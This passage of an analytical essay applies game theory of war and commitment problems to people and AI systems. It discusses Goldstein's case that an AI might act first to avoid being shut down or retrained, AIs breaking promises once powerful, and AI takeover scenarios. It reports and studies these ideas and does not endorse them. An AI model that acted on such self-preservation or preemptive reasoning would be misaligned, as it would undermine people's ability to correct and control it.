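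The calculation covers the power to give, but the power to take works differently. Suppose the strong party can take goods worth 1 to it and 2 to the weak party. It will leave them alone only if θ, the weight it gives to the weak party's welfare, is above 0.5, and this threshold doesn't fall as it gets better at taking. An AI that cares enough about people to be generous with medical advice might still take their farmland.

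The calculation also does not show that trained systems have any such concern. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the dominant approach to AI research works against cooperation because it produces agents that treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback. It proposes testing AI systems with counterparts that adapt to them, and designing institutions and a lasting role for human choice into the systems from the start. The paper makes an argument about how to do research and offers no experimental evidence that agents trained in the usual way lack concern.

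In present models, behaviour that resembles concern can be fragile. When Huynh and colleagues told the Claude and Gemini models that only their own payoff mattered, the models' payments nearly stopped. But those payments had helped no one, so they may have come from habit rather than concern.

An AI that cares about people might also lose out to one that doesn't. Helping uses resources that a rival could spend on growth, and owners who want the most profitable AI would choose the rival. Yudkowsky similarly argues that developers would regard AIs that are content with little as failures and replace them with more ambitious ones. This pressure would be slight if helping took less than a billionth of an AI's energy, as it would if the AI had captured the rest of the Sun's output and only had to leave Earth its sunlight. The pressure would be much stronger early on, when AIs would be competing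 mostly for Earth's land and energy.

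## Can a bargain outlast a shift in power?

In most of the cases so far, the gap in power stayed the same while the parties dealt with each other. When one side is growing stronger, a fair deal that both would accept today can fail because that side will later have the power and a reason to break it. This is called a commitment problem.

### Why the declining side attacks first

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this problem to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off. Suppose two sides divide 100 in every round. If they fight, each loses 10 once and the winner takes everything from then on. The rising side has a 30% chance of winning a war in the first round and an 80% chance in any later round. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, all the rounds together are worth 1,000.

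If they fight in the first round, the declining side can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 10 = 690 and the rising side 290. Both would do better with a permanent split of 70 and 30, which is worth 700 and 300.

But from the second round on, the rising side could get 790 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 300. The declining side could then expect only 190 from a war, so it would accept 19 per round, and the rising side could demand the other 81 without fighting. Even if the declining side got all 100 in the first round, peace would be worth only 100 + 0.9 × 190 = 271 to it, so it attacks at once.

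A promise of restraint does not help, because the rising side would have the same reason to break it. The declining side might threaten to fight later if the rising side demanded more than 30, but by then it would gain no more by fighting than by accepting 19. Fearon stresses that neither side has to misjudge the other or fear an attack for war to occur. The declining side fights because of the terms it would have to accept in peacetime.

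A long future makes this problem worse:

| δ | Declining side fights at once | Most it can expect from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78 | 103 |
| 0.4 | 107 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 690 | 271 |

By Fearon's formula, the declining side prefers to fight once the discount factor δ exceeds about 0.42. Patience undermines peace here because a more patient declining side gives more weight to what it will get after the shift, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience supports cooperation.

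Tit-for-tat can't sustain cooperation if one defection can eliminate the partner. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The one who is shot can't retaliate, so the prospect of a long future together doesn't deter either from shooting.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that peace fails when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what peace saves. In the example, the rising side could secure 290 by fighting now, but waiting a round and then fighting is worth 0.9 × 790 = 711 today. The difference is 421, while peace saves only 20, the total that war would destroy.

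A slower shift in power can prevent a war without preserving the original terms. If the rising side's chance of winning grew by only three percentage points per round, war would be avoidable, but the rising side would have to give up 96 of the 100 in the first round and slightly less in each later one. Its chance of winning would reach 80% after 17 rounds. The declining side would never gain by attacking, but it would end up with 19 per round.

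### What people do when power shifts

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested this prediction with 230 students. In each game, a rising player and a declining player divided 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player made the offers, and the declining player could accept them or fight for all 20 tokens. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens.

In the main version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80% to 30%. Fighting immediately was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens, more than the rising player could offer in the first stage. In a second version, the chance started at 70%, so fighting was worth only 9 tokens and an offer of 9 or 10 should have prevented it. A third version kept the large shift but bound the rising player to its plan for the second stage.

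| Version | Predicted early wars | Actual early wars |
|---|---|---|
| Large shift | always | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | never | 41.0% |
| Large shift, binding plan | never | 44.3% |

The differences are in the predicted direction but much smaller than predicted. In the first two versions, rising players also announced a non-binding plan for the second stage, but this had no effect on whether the declining player fought. The declining players were right to ignore these plans, since rising players who reached the second stage in the main version offered an average of 0.47 tokens out of 10.

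Binding plans prevented fewer wars than they could have, partly because rising players offered too little. In 42% of cases they offered less than the 11 tokens a declining player could expect from fighting. Declining players fought after 60% of these low offers and 32% of the higher ones. Abbink and colleagues also found fewer early wars when players could send each other messages or kept the same partner. When fighting cost 9 tokens instead of 5, early wars almost disappeared if the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage.

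*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested how the probability of another round affects bargaining when power shifts. One player's chance of winning rose from 30% to 70% after the first round. In theory, the other player should accept a good enough first offer when the probability of another round is 0.3 and always fight when it is 0.7. Once participants had some experience, they rejected 51% of first offers at the lower probability and 63% at the higher one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among offers of at least half, the rejection rates were 45% and 61%, a wider and clearer difference.

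Both experiments suggest that people respond to a coming loss of power, though less consistently than the theory predicts. Many fought when they had no material reason to, and many accepted deals that left them exposed. The players risked only small sums, and none could lose the ability to play again.

### Would people and AI systems fight?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these ideas to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. Goldstein expects three causes of war to be unusually strong in this case.

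One obstacle to a bargain is disagreement about who would win a war. If two sides divide 100 once and each would lose 10 by fighting, they can find a peaceful split as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 120%. They can still agree if each puts its chances at 55%, but not if each puts them at 65%. Goldstein argues that such disagreement is likely because test scores do not translate into a chance of victory, researchers cannot read an AI's plans from its internal workings, and there has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from.

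Goldstein acknowledges that two sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. But an AI might analyse the evidence differently from people, both sides would have reason to bluff, and some people might assume that an AI will always obey. There is some evidence that disagreement about the odds matters less than the shift in power. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) found in laboratory experiments that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but that private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

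The second cause is the shift in power. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they can increasingly help build better AI. People would be losing power relative to AI, which would give them a reason to shut an AI down while they still could. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to act first.

Some of the things they would bargain over, such as an off-switch or an AI's right to improve itself, are also sources of power. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a little of it would shift power slightly. But Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two sides bargain over a source of power and never fight, if small concessions change their chances of winning only slightly. Limited self-improvement might therefore be negotiable if its effects were gradual and people could measure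 them. Sudden jumps in ability would be more dangerous, and an off-switch is harder to divide into small concessions.

Goldstein's third cause is about how far a war would spread. Enemies often limit a war by respecting obvious boundaries, called focal points, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Goldstein doubts that people and AIs could count on this, because an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own for people to spare in return, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

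One reply to this argument comes from Fearon, who finds it far-fetched that a small number of states would fail to solve such a problem if coordination were the only obstacle, since they could talk. People and AIs could talk too, though they would still have to agree on what counts as an equal concession. Goldstein mentions a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard to publish "price lists", which for people and AIs might match each human city with a computing cluster.

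Goldstein's analysis does not extend to AIs vastly stronger than people. Such an AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, and Goldstein compares people in that situation to ants whose hill someone steps on. In the numerical example, if the rising side became certain to win, the declining side could not get even 19 per round by threatening to fight.

### Making deals while the AI is weak

Goldstein's remedies include capping the growth of AI capabilities and increasing trade between people and AIs. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops the second idea, proposing that AI systems be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations can.

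Salib and Goldstein begin with current law, under which an AI is the property of a company. The company has reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own. An AI that expects this has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by trying to disable the other.

They reject several simpler remedies. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would not be credible, because people might withdraw it as AIs became more capable. A single contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would also fail, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

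Salib and Goldstein instead favour many small exchanges. For example, people might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A court could enforce each contract, and both sides would gain from it. If either side attacked, it would lose the gains from all future trade.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, trade adds 50 to the 100 in every round and ends if the two sides fight. If people, the declining side, get 70 per round and the AI gets 80, people expect 700 from peace and 690 from attacking at once. From the second round on, the AI's share is worth 800 and it could get only 790 by fighting, so both sides now prefer this arrangement to war.

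The AI could still demand better terms, since people would accept 19 per round if their only alternative were to fight. People who foresaw this would attack at once unless they expected to keep most of the gains from trade. They might keep them by refusing to trade on worse terms, but only while the AI needed what they were selling. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something valuable to offer for longer than many assume, partly because of comparative advantage. But comparative advantage does not guarantee people a living, as the discussion of Thompson's model showed.

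Trade can also speed up the shift in power, particularly if people pay an AI in computing power. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, model trade between a rising power and a declining one. They predict that a medium level of economic integration leads to war, because it strengthens the rising side quickly while the declining side's sanctions remain weak, and that at a high level the threat of severe sanctions keeps the peace. If they are right, moderate trade with a fast-improving AI could be riskier than extensive trade.

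*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a different bargain, in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence and it promises in return to spend a large share of its resources on a future they would find wonderful. The supplement gives two reasons to expect the AI to break that promise. It would probably not value keeping promises for their own sake, and nobody could punish it for breaking one.

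Salib and Goldstein could accept this conclusion, since they also doubt that one great promise can secure peace. They consider moderately powerful AIs that courts and governments can still restrain, and their exchanges do not depend on an AI honouring a debt once it can no longer be restrained. The supplement allows that weaker AIs may keep deals. But as an AI grows more powerful, Salib and Goldstein expect continued trade to give it a reason for peace, while the supplement argues that a superintelligence would gain nothing by sharing with people. A long record of completed trades would not settle this disagreement, because an AI that still needed people would trade with them whatever it planned to do later.

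It also matters who performs last. In the supplement's bargain, the AI does, when it is strongest. If an AI instead delivers a cure first and people pay later, the people may not be reliable either. The supplement notes that in mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers when users promised it $2,000, and that some people considered this ordinary prompt-writing and never intended to pay. It condemns the practice, even though it considers ChatGPT probably not sentient. Goldstein warns that people may see AIs as outsiders and that leaders may blame AIs for lost jobs. Enforceable contracts would protect AIs from such treatment and give them more reason to accept deferred payment.

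### What could bind the stronger side

A third party could hold assets that the rising side would lose by breaking the agreement. In the original example without trade, the rising side gains 810 − 300 = 510 by demanding 81 per round instead of 30, so a deposit worth more than 510 would remove the incentive to break the agreement. But the rising side's share under the agreement is worth only 300, so it could not pay the deposit from it. The third party would also have to keep the deposit from an AI that had become much stronger since paying it.

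Reputation could restrain an AI that wanted to deal with other powerful agents, if those agents took its treatment of people as a sign of how it would treat them. As a historical reason for doubt, the supplement cites European powers, which broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist, despite any damage they expected to their reputations. Advanced AIs might also be able to examine each other's reasoning directly, in which case they would learn little from a broken promise to people.

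Promises could be binding if agents could examine how each other make decisions. The supplement describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. People cannot use this method with an AI that will become superintelligent, because they cannot work out how it would then make decisions. The AI could offer them tools for checking, but they would have to trust the tools.

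Two superintelligences could also exchange power gradually. In the supplement's example, they jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both trust, then hand power to it in small amounts until it can enforce their agreement. People could not easily join, because they would also have to verify the third AI. If people instead gave up power to an AI in small steps, they could get better terms along the way, but nothing would bind the AI once it had all the power they were giving up.

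The remaining possibility is to train an AI to keep its promises even when it gains nothing by doing so. People often do this, which the supplement attributes to emotions that evolved because a good reputation was useful. According to the supplement, training is unlikely to produce the same emotions in an AI, and they are unlikely to survive as the AI becomes superintelligent. Present experiments can test only part of this forecast. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, software enforced the contracts, so the results do not show whether the models would have kept them voluntarily. Huynh and colleagues' results suggest that a habit of keeping promises could also be easy to override.

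Even a real disposition to keep promises helps only if people can recognise it. The supplement compares people deciding whether to trust a promise to someone paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The car is worth buying only if it is at least 80% likely to work. In the example of the shift from 30% to 80%, the declining side would need to be about 98% sure that the rising side would keep to the split of 70 and 30, because attacking at once is worth almost as much as the promised split. If each side lost 200 by fighting instead of 10, being 68% sure would be enough. People who depended on an AI, and would lose a great deal by shutting it down, might therefore have reason to accept its promise on much weaker evidence.
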